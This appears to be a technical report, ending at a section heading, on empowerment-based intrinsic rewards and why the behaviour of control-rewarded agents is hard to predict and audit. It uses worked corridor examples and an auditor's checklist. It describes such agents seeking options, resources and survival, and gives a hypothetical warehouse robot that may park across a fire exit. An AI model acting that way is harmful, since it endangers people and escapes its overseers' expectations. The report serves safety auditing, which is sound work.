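# Agents rewarded for control: empowerment and mutual-information objectives, and the difficulty of predicting and auditing what they do

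## What it means to reward an agent for control

Empowerment measures, in bits, how far an agent's actions can determine what the agent later observes. If an agent has zero bits, its actions don't affect what it is likely to observe. With three bits, it can reliably bring about any one of eight futures that it can tell apart. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 as part of a hypothesis about how animals survive and evolve. Machine-learning researchers now use it and related measures to train agents that have no task.

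In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action using a rule called the *policy*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A designer usually writes the reward by hand for a particular task, counting, for example, points in a game, metres walked or parcels delivered. An *intrinsic reward* is instead computed from the agent's own actions and observations. This makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict, because there is no stated goal to consult and the prediction has to come from the reward formula and the environment.

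*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts the reward formulas in use into three families. Curiosity rewards depend on the agent's predictions. Entropy rewards depend on how widely the agent's visits spread over the possible states. Competency rewards, which include empowerment, depend on the relation between what the agent chooses and what follows.

### One utility for any body

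In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were dissatisfied that designers write a new utility function by hand for each system and task, and they wondered whether nature had a more general solution. In their companion paper *Empowerment*, published the same year, they gave the examples of sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account, which look like separate utilities but all provide options. Othello players had found a similar rule of thumb, which is to keep your "mobility" high, meaning the number of moves open to you.

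The hope was to find one utility that fits any body with sensors and limbs. It should also be local, so that an animal could work it out from its near surroundings without a map of the whole world or a long history. Evolution gives sparse feedback, and a single wrong move can kill, so this utility might help an animal do well in situations for which it has inherited no instinct. The slogan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

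This is still a hypothesis. In *Empowerment*, a review of the first years of work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) split it into claims about behaviour, evolution and artificial intelligence, and said the evidence settled none of them. They also noted that the idea fails as engineering when the designer wants a state with few options, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go there.

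Counting the available actions, as in Othello, is not a good general measure of control, because many actions can have the same result and one action can have several. An agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same observation has no control. A usable count has to treat actions with the same result as one and give less weight to actions with unreliable results, and information theory already had a quantity that does both.

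### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits, and a certainty has none. *Conditional entropy*, $H(Y\mid X)$, is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two, or how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about the other:

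$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Take a box with two buttons and two lamps. The left button lights the left lamp and the right button lights the right lamp, except that on 10% of presses the wiring swaps them. Suppose that an agent presses each button half the time. Then each lamp lights half the time, and $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Someone who knows which button the agent pressed still faces a 10% chance of a swap, and the uncertainty in a 10/90 gamble is

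$$H(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The press therefore carries $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits to the lamps. With no swapping it would carry the full bit. With 50% swapping it would carry nothing, since the lamps would light at random. (With 100% swapping the figure climbs back to 1 bit. Wiring that is always wrong is as controllable as wiring that is always right.)

Now let the agent press left nine times out of ten. The box has not changed, but the left lamp now lights 82% of the time, $H(Y)$ falls to 0.68 bits, and the mutual information drops to 0.21. An agent that always presses left transmits nothing. Mutual information thus depends on the agent's habits as well as on the box. *Channel capacity* removes the habits by taking the best case over all of them:

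$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

For this box the best case is the even split, and the capacity is 0.53 bits however the agent in fact behaves.

Mutual information and capacity also differ in a way that matters to anyone working from logs. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is the same from lamp to button as from button to lamp, and it can be large when a third thing drives both. Capacity, as Klyubin and his co-authors use it, assumes that someone can set the input freely. Salge and colleagues therefore require the probabilities in the formula to come from intervention, or from data in which one can rule out common causes and reverse influence.

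### The 2005 definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from what an agent does to what it observes afterwards. With the present state $s$ written in, the $n$-step version is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t, A_{t+1}, \dots, A_{t+n-1};\; S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

where $p(a)$ ranges over all ways of mixing whole action sequences. To evaluate it, fix the present state and list every sequence of $n$ actions. For each sequence, write down the probability of each state in which the agent could find itself $n$ steps later. Then search for the mix of sequences that makes the mutual information largest. The number $n$ is the *horizon*. If every sequence has exactly one result, the search is trivial and the answer is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states within reach, which is why eight reachable futures make three bits.

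The original formula left the present state implicit, and *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) made it explicit. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions correlate strongly with the room it is in, but within either room it always takes the same action, so knowing the action gives almost no information about what comes next. An objective computed without fixing the present state can reward this kind of correlation instead of control.

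A sequence of actions can give an agent more control than the sum of each action's influence. In Belikov's two-step example, the agent picks 0 or 1 twice. It sees a blank after the first choice, and after the second it sees 1 if its choices differed and 0 if they matched. The first choice doesn't affect what the agent sees next, and the second alone doesn't help predict the result if the first was random and has been forgotten. Together the two choices determine the result, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit, while the one-step influences add up to zero.

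In the 2005 definition, $S_{t+n}$ is the reading of the agent's own sensor, so the formula counts only control that the agent can perceive. The companion paper gives the example of a neurosurgeon who may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to your empowerment. Similarly, turning a book's page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as the same action if the sensor registers only which page is open, but as two actions if it also registers the hands. Someone therefore has to choose which parts of the world to count, called the *measured variables*, and this choice can change the calculated empowerment considerably even when the agent and its surroundings stay the same.

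### What the formula pays for

For a single step, write $S'$ for the next state and $A$ for the action. The mutual information splits into

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A,s)$$

$H(S'\mid s)$ measures the spread of outcomes available from the current state. It is large when the agent's choices lead to many different states in roughly equal proportion. $H(S'\mid A,s)$ measures the uncertainty remaining once the action is known, and is large when the same action can lead to different outcomes. The reward is high when many outcomes are possible and the agent's action reliably determines which one occurs. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, calls these two ingredients variety and controllability.

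A few small cases show how they trade off. The figures assume that the agent uses its available actions equally often.

| Situation | $H(S'\mid s)$ | $H(S'\mid A,s)$ | Control, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door, pushed or pulled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A die, thrown with either hand | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Two buttons, 10% swapping | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| A light switch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A dial with ten settings | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |

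The die and the locked door get the same score, although the die's outcomes vary and the door's do not. The dial scores highest in the table, and would do so whether it set the volume of a radio or the dose of a drug. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study of how children and adults explore, makes the same point about the objective in general, which is that the agent maximises the link between action and outcome regardless of what the outcome is worth.

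An agent can also have a large $H(S'\mid s)$ without travelling far. Belikov notes that an agent could score well while staying in a small area, provided that the area holds many states and the agent can switch among them at will. This reward may therefore not lead an agent to explore its whole environment.

A curious agent, in its simplest form, learns to predict the next state and receives its prediction error as reward. Belikov points out that this error corresponds to $H(S'\mid A,s)$, the term that empowerment subtracts. In front of a television showing static, the curious agent may stay for good, since noisy regions are, in the words of *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), "a reliable source of both surprisal and novelty." More refined versions of curiosity, such as rewarding improvement in prediction, are less prone to this problem. The control-seeking agent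 earns nothing from the static, but it can get stuck at the ten-setting dial. Salge and colleagues regard the two drives as complements. Curiosity helps an agent learn how its surroundings work, and empowerment ranks the places in them once it knows.

### The hiker at the summit and the hiker on the trail

So far, "rewarded for control" has covered both being in control and exerting control, which are different things. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two hikers on a mountain. One climbs to the summit and stays there, in control because every trail is still open. The other starts at the summit and exerts control by taking one of the trails down.

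*Potential empowerment* is what the summit offers. It is the capacity defined above, a property of a place, and it does not depend on what anyone standing there goes on to do. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information that a particular set of behaviours achieves from that place. Ji and colleagues define it with a code $Z$ that selects one behaviour from the set and a future state $S_+$. Split into variety and leftover uncertainty, as before, it reads:

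$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(s, \pi) = H_{\pi}(S_+ \mid s) - H_{\pi}(S_+ \mid Z, s), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(s, \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the whole set of behaviours, $s$ is the starting state, and the subscript on $H$ means that the future states are those this set produces. Unlike the action sequences in the original 2005 version, these behaviours can react to what happens along the way. A discount factor, rather than a fixed number of steps, now sets how far ahead $S_+$ lies. Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 thesis.

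Suppose that four trails lead from a summit to four different valleys and that a hiker never gets lost. The summit then has a potential empowerment of 2 bits. A set of four behaviours achieves all 2 bits if each follows a different trail, but none if they all end in the same valley, even though the summit's potential empowerment is unchanged. In this report, "empowerment" alone always means potential empowerment.

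The two quantities train different agents. If the reward at each step is the potential empowerment of the current state, then the policy that maximises it solves

$$\pi_{\text{pot}} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_t)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This agent goes to the summit and remains there, because every step spent at the top pays 2 bits and every step down a trail pays less. Training on effective empowerment instead produces a set of distinguishable behaviours, or learned *skills*, each heading off somewhere different. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained both kinds of policy together and could watch them take turns. In a walled arena, the potential policy walked a simulated ant-like robot to the middle and kept it there. The skills then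 took over and sent the robot outwards in all directions. The potential policy gathers control, in their description, and the skills spend it.

Past influence is therefore a poor guide to this kind of agent. If the hiker at the summit stands still, a log of its actions would contain no variation and the mutual information computed from that log would be zero, even though the hiker's empowerment was 2 bits throughout. Salge and colleagues similarly warn that the mix of actions that achieves the capacity is hypothetical, and that an agent that maximises empowerment does not choose its actions from that mix. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) suggest imagining the agent's body with its controller removed, an "empty shell", and asking what that shell could do. Papers on skill learning sometimes use "empowerment" for the effective kind, so anyone assessing an "empowerment-maximising" system should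 first find out which quantity produced the reward.

### Two levels of prediction

A forecast about such an agent can describe either a general kind of behaviour, such as staying alive and keeping its options open, or a particular action, such as building a wall at a given spot.

Researchers can predict fairly directly from the empowerment formula what kind of behaviour to expect. A dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero, and an agent that maximises empowerment well should avoid dying. The only fact about the environment this argument needs is that death ends control. Researchers used this kind of reasoning to predict that agents would survive, gather resources and reshape their surroundings, well before anyone could train a capable agent on the objective in a large environment. Ji, Lin and colleagues then reported all three behaviours in Crafter, an open-ended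 game in which a player collects materials, makes tools and fights off zombies.

The agents' specific behaviors were discovered by running them. Early in training, the agent in Crafter built a "house" out of plants and crafting tables when enemies were nearby. Crafting tables are meant for making tools, and the reward, which measured control over the agent's inventory, included nothing about walls. The published picture of the house comes from a single training run. In another test, a robot gripper had to deal with three cubes in the corner of a play area, and the reward measured control over the cubes' positions. That choice of variables implies that the gripper should end up close to the cubes, but it took observation to find that the gripper would move behind them and wait there. This makes sense in hindsight, presumably because the open space was on the other side, but an explanation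 found afterward is little help to someone who has to approve the system beforehand.

An auditor needs to predict both the kind of behaviour and the particular actions. The kind of behaviour can be predicted before any training, and the auditor can use it to decide what to look for and which permissions to withhold. But harm usually depends on the particular actions. For example, if a warehouse robot is rewarded for its control over where the boxes are, an auditor can predict from the formula that it will stay near boxes it can move and avoid dead ends, but whether it will park across the fire exit depends on the floor plan.

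Observation can settle that question for one floor plan. If the robot leaves the exit clear in a hundred trials, the auditor has learned something about this building with these shelves. If somebody then moves a shelf, the record of trials doesn't show whether the move matters. The forecast about the kind of behavior to expect becomes useful again here, because it identifies the changes that call for new tests, namely those that alter how many arrangements of boxes the robot can reach from each spot. One such change would be moving a shelf so that the fire exit becomes the best-connected place in the room.

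## Choosing the variables, the horizon and the start: a small world worked by hand

Empowerment has no value until someone has filled in the blanks in its formula. A developer has to settle six things:

1. which actions the agent has
2. which parts of the world are measured variables, and at what resolution
3. how many steps ahead to look
4. how much noise there is, and where
5. whether the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance or may react along the way
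6. how the agent acts on the numbers, either by stepping to the best neighbouring state or by planning for the long run

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), an account of what makes something an agent, defines empowerment only for a fixed starting state, a fixed horizon and a fixed readout (the function that selects what to measure). *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds a resolution and the energy used. The instruction "reward control" specifies none of these. A corridor of seven cells is small enough to work out the effect of each by hand.

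### An empty corridor

Number the cells 1 to 7. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it was. Every sequence of moves has one certain result, so empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|$$

where $R_n(s)$ is the set of states in which the agent can find itself after $n$ steps. From cell 4, two steps can end in any of cells 2 to 6, so the value is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. From cell 1, two steps can end only in cells 1, 2 or 3, which gives 1.58 bits. The full map, in bits, looks like this:

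| Horizon | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.58 | 2.81 | 2.58 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2.58 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.58 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.58 |
| 6 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

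It is reasonable to predict that this agent will go to the middle, but the prediction is exactly right only at horizon 3, where cell 4 alone has the highest empowerment, $\log_2 7 = 2.81$ bits. At horizon 2, cells 3, 4 and 5 tie for the highest. They tie again at horizon 4, where each can reach the whole corridor. By horizon 6 every cell can reach every other, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

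Empowerment also evens out across larger worlds as the horizon grows. In Salge and colleagues' first example, a ten-by-ten maze, the five-step values range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to about 46 reachable squares. With 100 steps the agent could get from any square to any other, so every square would have the same value, $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent finds no place better than any other. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) maps a small grid world at 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and the 32-step map is nearly flat.

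Their remedy is to stop choosing a single horizon and add up many of them, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the contribution of the longer ones:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

In the corridor, this picks out cell 4 for any positive $\lambda$, as long as the sum reaches at least three steps. But cells 3 and 4 differ only at the three-step horizon, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ cell 4 scores 0.06 bits higher than cell 3. The developer also still has to choose a number, now $\lambda$ instead of $n$.

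Ji and colleagues measure the agent's influence at a random stopping time controlled by a discount factor $\gamma$. The average wait is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 1 step for a discount of 0.5 and 19 steps for 0.95. They tried both discounts on grid worlds with a narrow door. In one grid, the best cells were in the middle of each half of the room at 0.5 and at the door at 0.95, although the room and the agent's abilities were the same in both runs.

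### A display in the last cell

Cell 7 now has a display. In one step, an agent there can set it to any of eight patterns, including the current one. A state is now a cell together with a pattern, which makes 56 states.

With horizon 2, an agent starting in cell 7 can stay there and leave the display showing any of eight patterns, set the display to any of the eight and then step left to cell 6, or walk left twice to cell 5 with the pattern unchanged. That makes $8 + 8 + 1 = 17$ outcomes, or 4.09 bits. From cell 6, the agent can step right and set the display (eight outcomes) or finish in cell 4, 5 or 6 with the pattern unchanged (three more), which makes 11 outcomes, or 3.46 bits. From cell 5, it can reach the display but has no step left to set it, so the value is still 2.32 bits.

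| What counts, and the horizon | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and display, 2 steps | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 3.46 | 4.09 |
| Position only, 2 steps | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Display only, 2 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Position and display, 3 steps | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.58 | 2.81 | 3.70 | 4.25 | 4.64 |

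The first two rows differ only in whether the display is a measured variable, but that changes cell 7 from the best place in the corridor to tied for worst. Experiments with a simulated ant and a ball, described later, show the same effect on a larger scale.

Salge and colleagues describe an earlier version with a box in the middle of a grid. When the agent could push the box and perceive its position, empowerment rose near the box. When it could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was the same everywhere, as if the box were absent. A box that the agent could not push lowered empowerment nearby by blocking its movement, whether or not the agent could perceive the box.

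The display also raises the value only of cells within reach of it, which means up to one step away at horizon 2 and up to two steps away at horizon 3. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, found the same pattern in a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger but was not told that this was its task. With a three-step horizon, empowerment rose at the passenger's location and up to two steps from it, because picking the passenger up was a new thing the taxi could do.

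Choosing a variable also means choosing the resolution at which to measure it. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the calculation rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, the agent can land on either side of a rounding boundary, so it seems to have two possible outcomes. From 1.0, both moves round to 1, so it seems to have only one. The line is the same everywhere, so the agent's preference for positions near a boundary comes only from the rounding.

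Measuring too much can also stop the objective from distinguishing between cells. Suppose the measured variables include a log of the agent's own recent actions. Every action sequence then has a different result by definition. In the empty corridor at horizon 2 there are nine sequences, so every cell again has the same score, $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. This could easily happen by accident in a software agent, because its surroundings often include a record of its actions.

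The list of available actions can also change the result. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* restricts the calculation to action sequences that fit within the agent's starting budget. If the corridor agent has only enough power for one move or one setting in its two steps, cell 7 offers nine outcomes (3.17 bits), but cells 2 to 6 all offer three, so an agent in cell 5 no longer has a reason to approach the display.

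If the display shows a random pattern at every step whatever the agent does, it adds no control, and cell 7 falls back to 1.58 bits. The display does add control if pressing a button scrambles it and leaving the button alone preserves the pattern. The agent cannot choose the new pattern, but it can choose whether to scramble the display, and that choice carries up to 0.72 bits. This is less than a full bit because one scramble in eight lands on the old pattern.

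In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyse a display that mixes the two cases. The agent's action determines one feature of each reading and a coin toss determines another, so four readings can appear, but the agent has only one bit of control.

### Where the agent starts and how it chooses

An agent needs a rule for using an empowerment map to choose its moves. The simplest is *greedy ascent*, in which the agent compares the states it could be in next and goes to the one with the highest empowerment. If the display is the measured variable and the horizon is 2, a greedy agent that starts in cell 5 steps to cell 6, then to cell 7, and stays there.

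Start the same agent one cell to the left. From cell 4 it can reach cells 3, 4 and 5, which all offer 2.32 bits. It has no gradient to follow, so its behaviour depends on how the program breaks ties:

- If the program prefers to stay, the agent remains in cell 4 for good.
- If the program takes the first tied move in the order left, right, stay, the agent shuttles between cells 3 and 4 for ever.
- If the program chooses evenly among tied moves, the agent wanders into cell 5 after five steps on average, and two steps later it is at the display.

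The tie-breaking rule decides here whether the agent ever touches the display, yet a developer might well leave it out of a description of the objective. If the horizon is one step longer, the rule no longer matters. The values in the last row of the table above rise with every cell from 1 to 7, so a greedy agent ends at the display from any start.

Jung and colleagues found that greedy ascent worked well in control problems such as balancing a pendulum, where smooth dynamics give the agent a slope to follow from a wide range of starting positions. Corridors, doors and switches produce plateaus, so the pendulum results are weak evidence about how greedy ascent will behave in worlds that contain them.

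An agent can also look several moves ahead before it evaluates empowerment. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) distinguish the number of actions the agent chooses now from the number of further steps the empowerment calculation then covers. If the corridor agent chooses two actions at a time, it can compare cell 4 with cell 6, where empowerment is 3.46 bits, and leave the plateau even though the empowerment horizon is still 2.

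Biehl and colleagues also distinguish an agent that always takes the best action from one that chooses at random, with better actions more likely. A common rule of the second kind, *softmax*, gives each action a weight of $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the action's value and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours high values. With $\beta = 1$ and empowerment in natural-logarithm units, the weights in this deterministic corridor equal the numbers of outcomes. An agent in cell 6 then moves left, stays or moves right with weights 5, 11 and 17, so it walks away from the display 15% of the time. Someone who saw that step in a log could easily mistake it for evidence of a different objective.

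The alternative to all of these is to treat empowerment as a reward and plan for the long run, as Schneider and colleagues do. A planner that maximises a discounted sum of rewards goes straight from cell 4 to the display, because its reward never falls along the way and is 4.09 bits per step once it arrives.

The agent's behaviour also depends on how the planner combines rewards over time. At horizon 2 every cell gives at least 1.58 bits a step, so the undiscounted total over an endless run is infinite for every policy, and all policies tie. The long-run average is 4.09 bits for any agent that eventually settles at the display, even if it first idles in cell 4 for a year. Of the three measures, only the discounted sum is higher for an agent that goes to the display at once than for one that delays.

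Viteri and colleagues proved a related result for their own display, which is part of a machine with an alarm. At startup the agent can either check whether the alarm will ever ring, which permanently switches off the display, or keep the display. The display provides one bit of control at every second step. If the score is an undiscounted total, an agent that checks the alarm 99 times in 100 ties with one that never checks it, because both expected totals are infinite. Under a long-run average or a discounted sum, only agents that never check are optimal.

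### Sequences fixed in advance and policies that react

The original definition of empowerment uses *open-loop* action sequences, which the agent chooses in full before acting and doesn't change along the way. Reactive, or *closed-loop*, policies can use what the agent observes as it acts. In the corridor so far, both give the same empowerment because the agent already knows the result of every move, so observing it adds no information.

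Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios while requiring much more computation, although Philippe Capdepuy had already found an example in which it increases empowerment. A small change to the display gives another example. Suppose the display has eight buttons whose labels are shuffled at random before every step, and an agent in cell 7 can read the current labels. The agent knows what its next press will do, so it can still reach 17 outcomes, and its empowerment is still 4.09 bits.

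From cell 6, the agent has to walk before it can press, and by the time it arrives the labels have changed. If it must commit to both actions in advance, its press scrambles the pattern. The choice between scrambling the pattern and leaving it alone was worth 0.72 bits, equivalent to $2^{0.72} = 1.65$ fully controllable patterns. Adding the three outcomes in cells 4, 5 and 6 gives $\log_2(3 + 1.65) = 2.22$ bits. If the agent can read the labels on arrival, it can produce any of the eight patterns, and cell 6 is worth 3.46 bits as before.

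This changes where the agent goes. On the open-loop map, cells 5, 6 and 7 have values of 2.32, 2.22 and 4.09 bits, so a greedy agent in cell 5 won't step into cell 6 and never reaches the display. On the reactive map, it goes straight there. An agent that plans ahead crosses cell 6 even on the open-loop map if its discount factor is above about 0.06. An auditor who calculates with fixed sequences could therefore clear a greedy agent that actually uses reactive policies and would go straight to the display.

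### Noise and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Once actions have uncertain results, counting reachable states overstates control, and someone has to search for the mix of actions that makes the mutual information largest. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published the standard method in 1972. It needs a table of $P(s'\mid a)$, the probability of each result $s'$ for each action $a$. For longer horizons, every whole sequence counts as one action. The steps are these:

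1. Begin with a mix $p(a)$ in which every action has some probability. An even mix is usual. An action that starts at zero stays at zero.
2. Work out how likely each result is overall: $q(s') = \sum_a p(a)\,P(s'\mid a)$.
3. For each action, measure how far its results stand out from that overall pattern:

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s'\mid a)}{q(s')}$$

4. Shift probability towards the actions that stand out most, by multiplying each $p(a)$ by $2^{d(a)}$ and rescaling so that the new probabilities add up to 1.
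5. Repeat from step 2 until the mix has almost stopped changing. The estimate of empowerment is the average of $d(a)$ under the current mix.

Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so each move succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. In the empty corridor with horizon 1, an agent in cell 1 remains there whether it moves left or stays, so these count as a single action, "stay". "Right" takes it to cell 2 half the time.

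With an even mix, the agent ends in cell 1 with probability 0.75 and in cell 2 with probability 0.25. For "stay", $d = \log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$. For "right",

$$d = \tfrac12 \log_2\frac{0.5}{0.75} + \tfrac12 \log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25} = 0.208$$

The average of the two is 0.311 bits, which is the estimate before any update. The first update then goes as follows:

| | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.500 | 0.500 |
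| $d(a)$, in bits | 0.415 | 0.208 |
| Old probability times $2^{d(a)}$ | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| New probability, after dividing by 1.244 | 0.536 | 0.464 |

The new mix carries 0.317 bits. With further rounds, the mix approaches a 60/40 split and the information approaches the capacity of 0.322 bits, compared with 1 bit on a dry floor. "Right" gets the 40% share because it is the less reliable signal.

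*Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (Pinto and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop updating. The rule takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of each new probability to the old one. Once the largest of these logarithms is below a chosen tolerance, the new mix is guaranteed to be within that tolerance of the true capacity. Here the largest after one update is $\log_2(0.536/0.5) = 0.10$, so the error is at most 0.10 bits, and the actual error is 0.005 bits. A tolerance of 0.10 would be too coarse to separate cells 3 and 4 in the weighted sum above, where the margin was 0.06.

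The version of the algorithm in Salge and colleagues' review multiplies by $e^{d}$, which is correct if $d$ is in natural-logarithm units (*nats*), but the review uses bits elsewhere. If $d$ is in bits, the factor should be $2^{d}$. Jung and colleagues report their taxi values in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits, so figures from different papers need converting before comparison.

Skipping the search and assuming that the agent uses all its actions equally often can greatly understate empowerment, as Jung and colleagues show. If an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another, equal use gives about 0.08 bits, as if the agent had almost no choice, while the capacity is 1 bit. In a three-state example of theirs, one state offers two reliable choices, but many longer sequences end in a trap. As the horizon grows from one step to five, the equal-use figure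 for that state falls from 1 bit to about 0.19, while empowerment stays at 1 bit.

The amount of noise is partly a modelling choice, even in a simulator. If positions are continuous and results are exact, infinitely many outcomes are distinguishable and empowerment can be infinite. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little noise to their simulated systems, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the agent's sensor for the same reason. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on mobile robots, argues that the amount of noise doesn't affect which state is best, because equal noise everywhere subtracts the same constant from every state's score. That holds when the noise is the same in every state and small compared with the spread of outcomes.

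The slippery corridor passes this test at horizon 1. Empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.32 in the end cells and from 1.58 to 0.58 in the others, so the ranking stays the same. If only cell 4 is slippery, however, its empowerment falls to 0.58 while its neighbours stay at 1.58, and the middle of the corridor now has the lowest empowerment. Noise that varies from place to place can therefore change the ranking, so an auditor needs to know where the noise is as well as how large it is.

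### What exact calculation costs

In a deterministic world, we can find the reachable states without listing every action sequence. We start from the present state, list the states one action away, then the states one action away from those, and so on. For the corridor with its display, that list never exceeds 56 entries.

This short cut doesn't work with noise, because the algorithm then needs a row of probabilities for every sequence. With $|A|$ actions there are $|A|^n$ sequences of length $n$, so each extra step multiplies the number by $|A|$ (*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, 2026). With three possible moves, there are 9 sequences at horizon 2, 729 at horizon 6 and 59,049 at horizon 10. If the program lists the eight display settings as separate actions, there are eleven actions, and horizon 10 needs about 26 billion rows.

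Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, proved that for $m$ inputs and a small error $\varepsilon$, the number of rounds of updating grows no faster than $\log(\log(m)/\varepsilon)$, which barely increases with $m$. But each round has to go through a table of $m$ inputs by $n$ outputs. With 26 billion sequences and 56 states, that table has about 1.5 trillion entries, and it gives the empowerment of only one starting state. The sampling method that Jung and colleagues use for continuous states needs even more computation, because the amount grows with the square of the number of sequences. They kept to horizons of about three to five steps.

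Faster hardware raises the limit only a little. Pinto and Ribeiro ran the algorithm on graphics processors for a communication channel that randomly deletes bits, and reached $2^{31}$ inputs, or about 2.1 billion. That many inputs would cover 19 steps for an agent with three actions and eight steps for an agent with eleven. They computed probabilities from small tables instead of storing them all, but this relied on regularities of that channel that an arbitrary environment may not have.

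### What to ask for in writing

An auditor should ask the developer to address each of the following points in writing, and should treat a missing answer as a gap in the forecast.

| Choice | What the developer should put in writing |
|---|---|
| Actions | The full list used in the calculation, including actions that work only in certain places and any budget on them. Any permission that the running agent has and the calculation leaves out. |
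| Measured variables | Each variable with its units and resolution, and whether any of them records the agent's own past actions. A list of things the agent can affect that the reward leaves out. |
| Horizon | The number of steps and how long a step lasts in real time. If a discount replaces the horizon, the discount and the average number of steps it implies. |
| Noise | Its size, where in the environment it occurs, and whether it comes from measurements of the real system or from an assumption. |
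| Sequences or policies | Whether the calculation uses fixed sequences or reactive policies, and which of the two the running agent uses. |
| Rule for acting | Greedy or planned, how many actions the agent chooses at a time, how it adds up future rewards, how it breaks ties and how much randomness it uses. |
| Start | Every starting state that the forecast covers. |
| Calculation | Exact or estimated, in bits or nats, and to what tolerance. |

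An agent may still disturb things its reward leaves out, so the list of omissions deserves particular attention. If the display is not a measured variable and the horizon is 6, every cell scores the same and every action is equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose between pressing the buttons and leaving them alone. If the display controls something that matters, the developer has to protect it by other means, such as removing the agent's permission to set it.

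When a world is small enough to calculate exactly, the auditor can also ask for the map itself and for the maps at horizons one step shorter and one step longer. If the preferred state differs between these maps, a forecast based on one of them depends on a horizon that the developer could easily have set differently.

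## Estimating control in environments too large to enumerate

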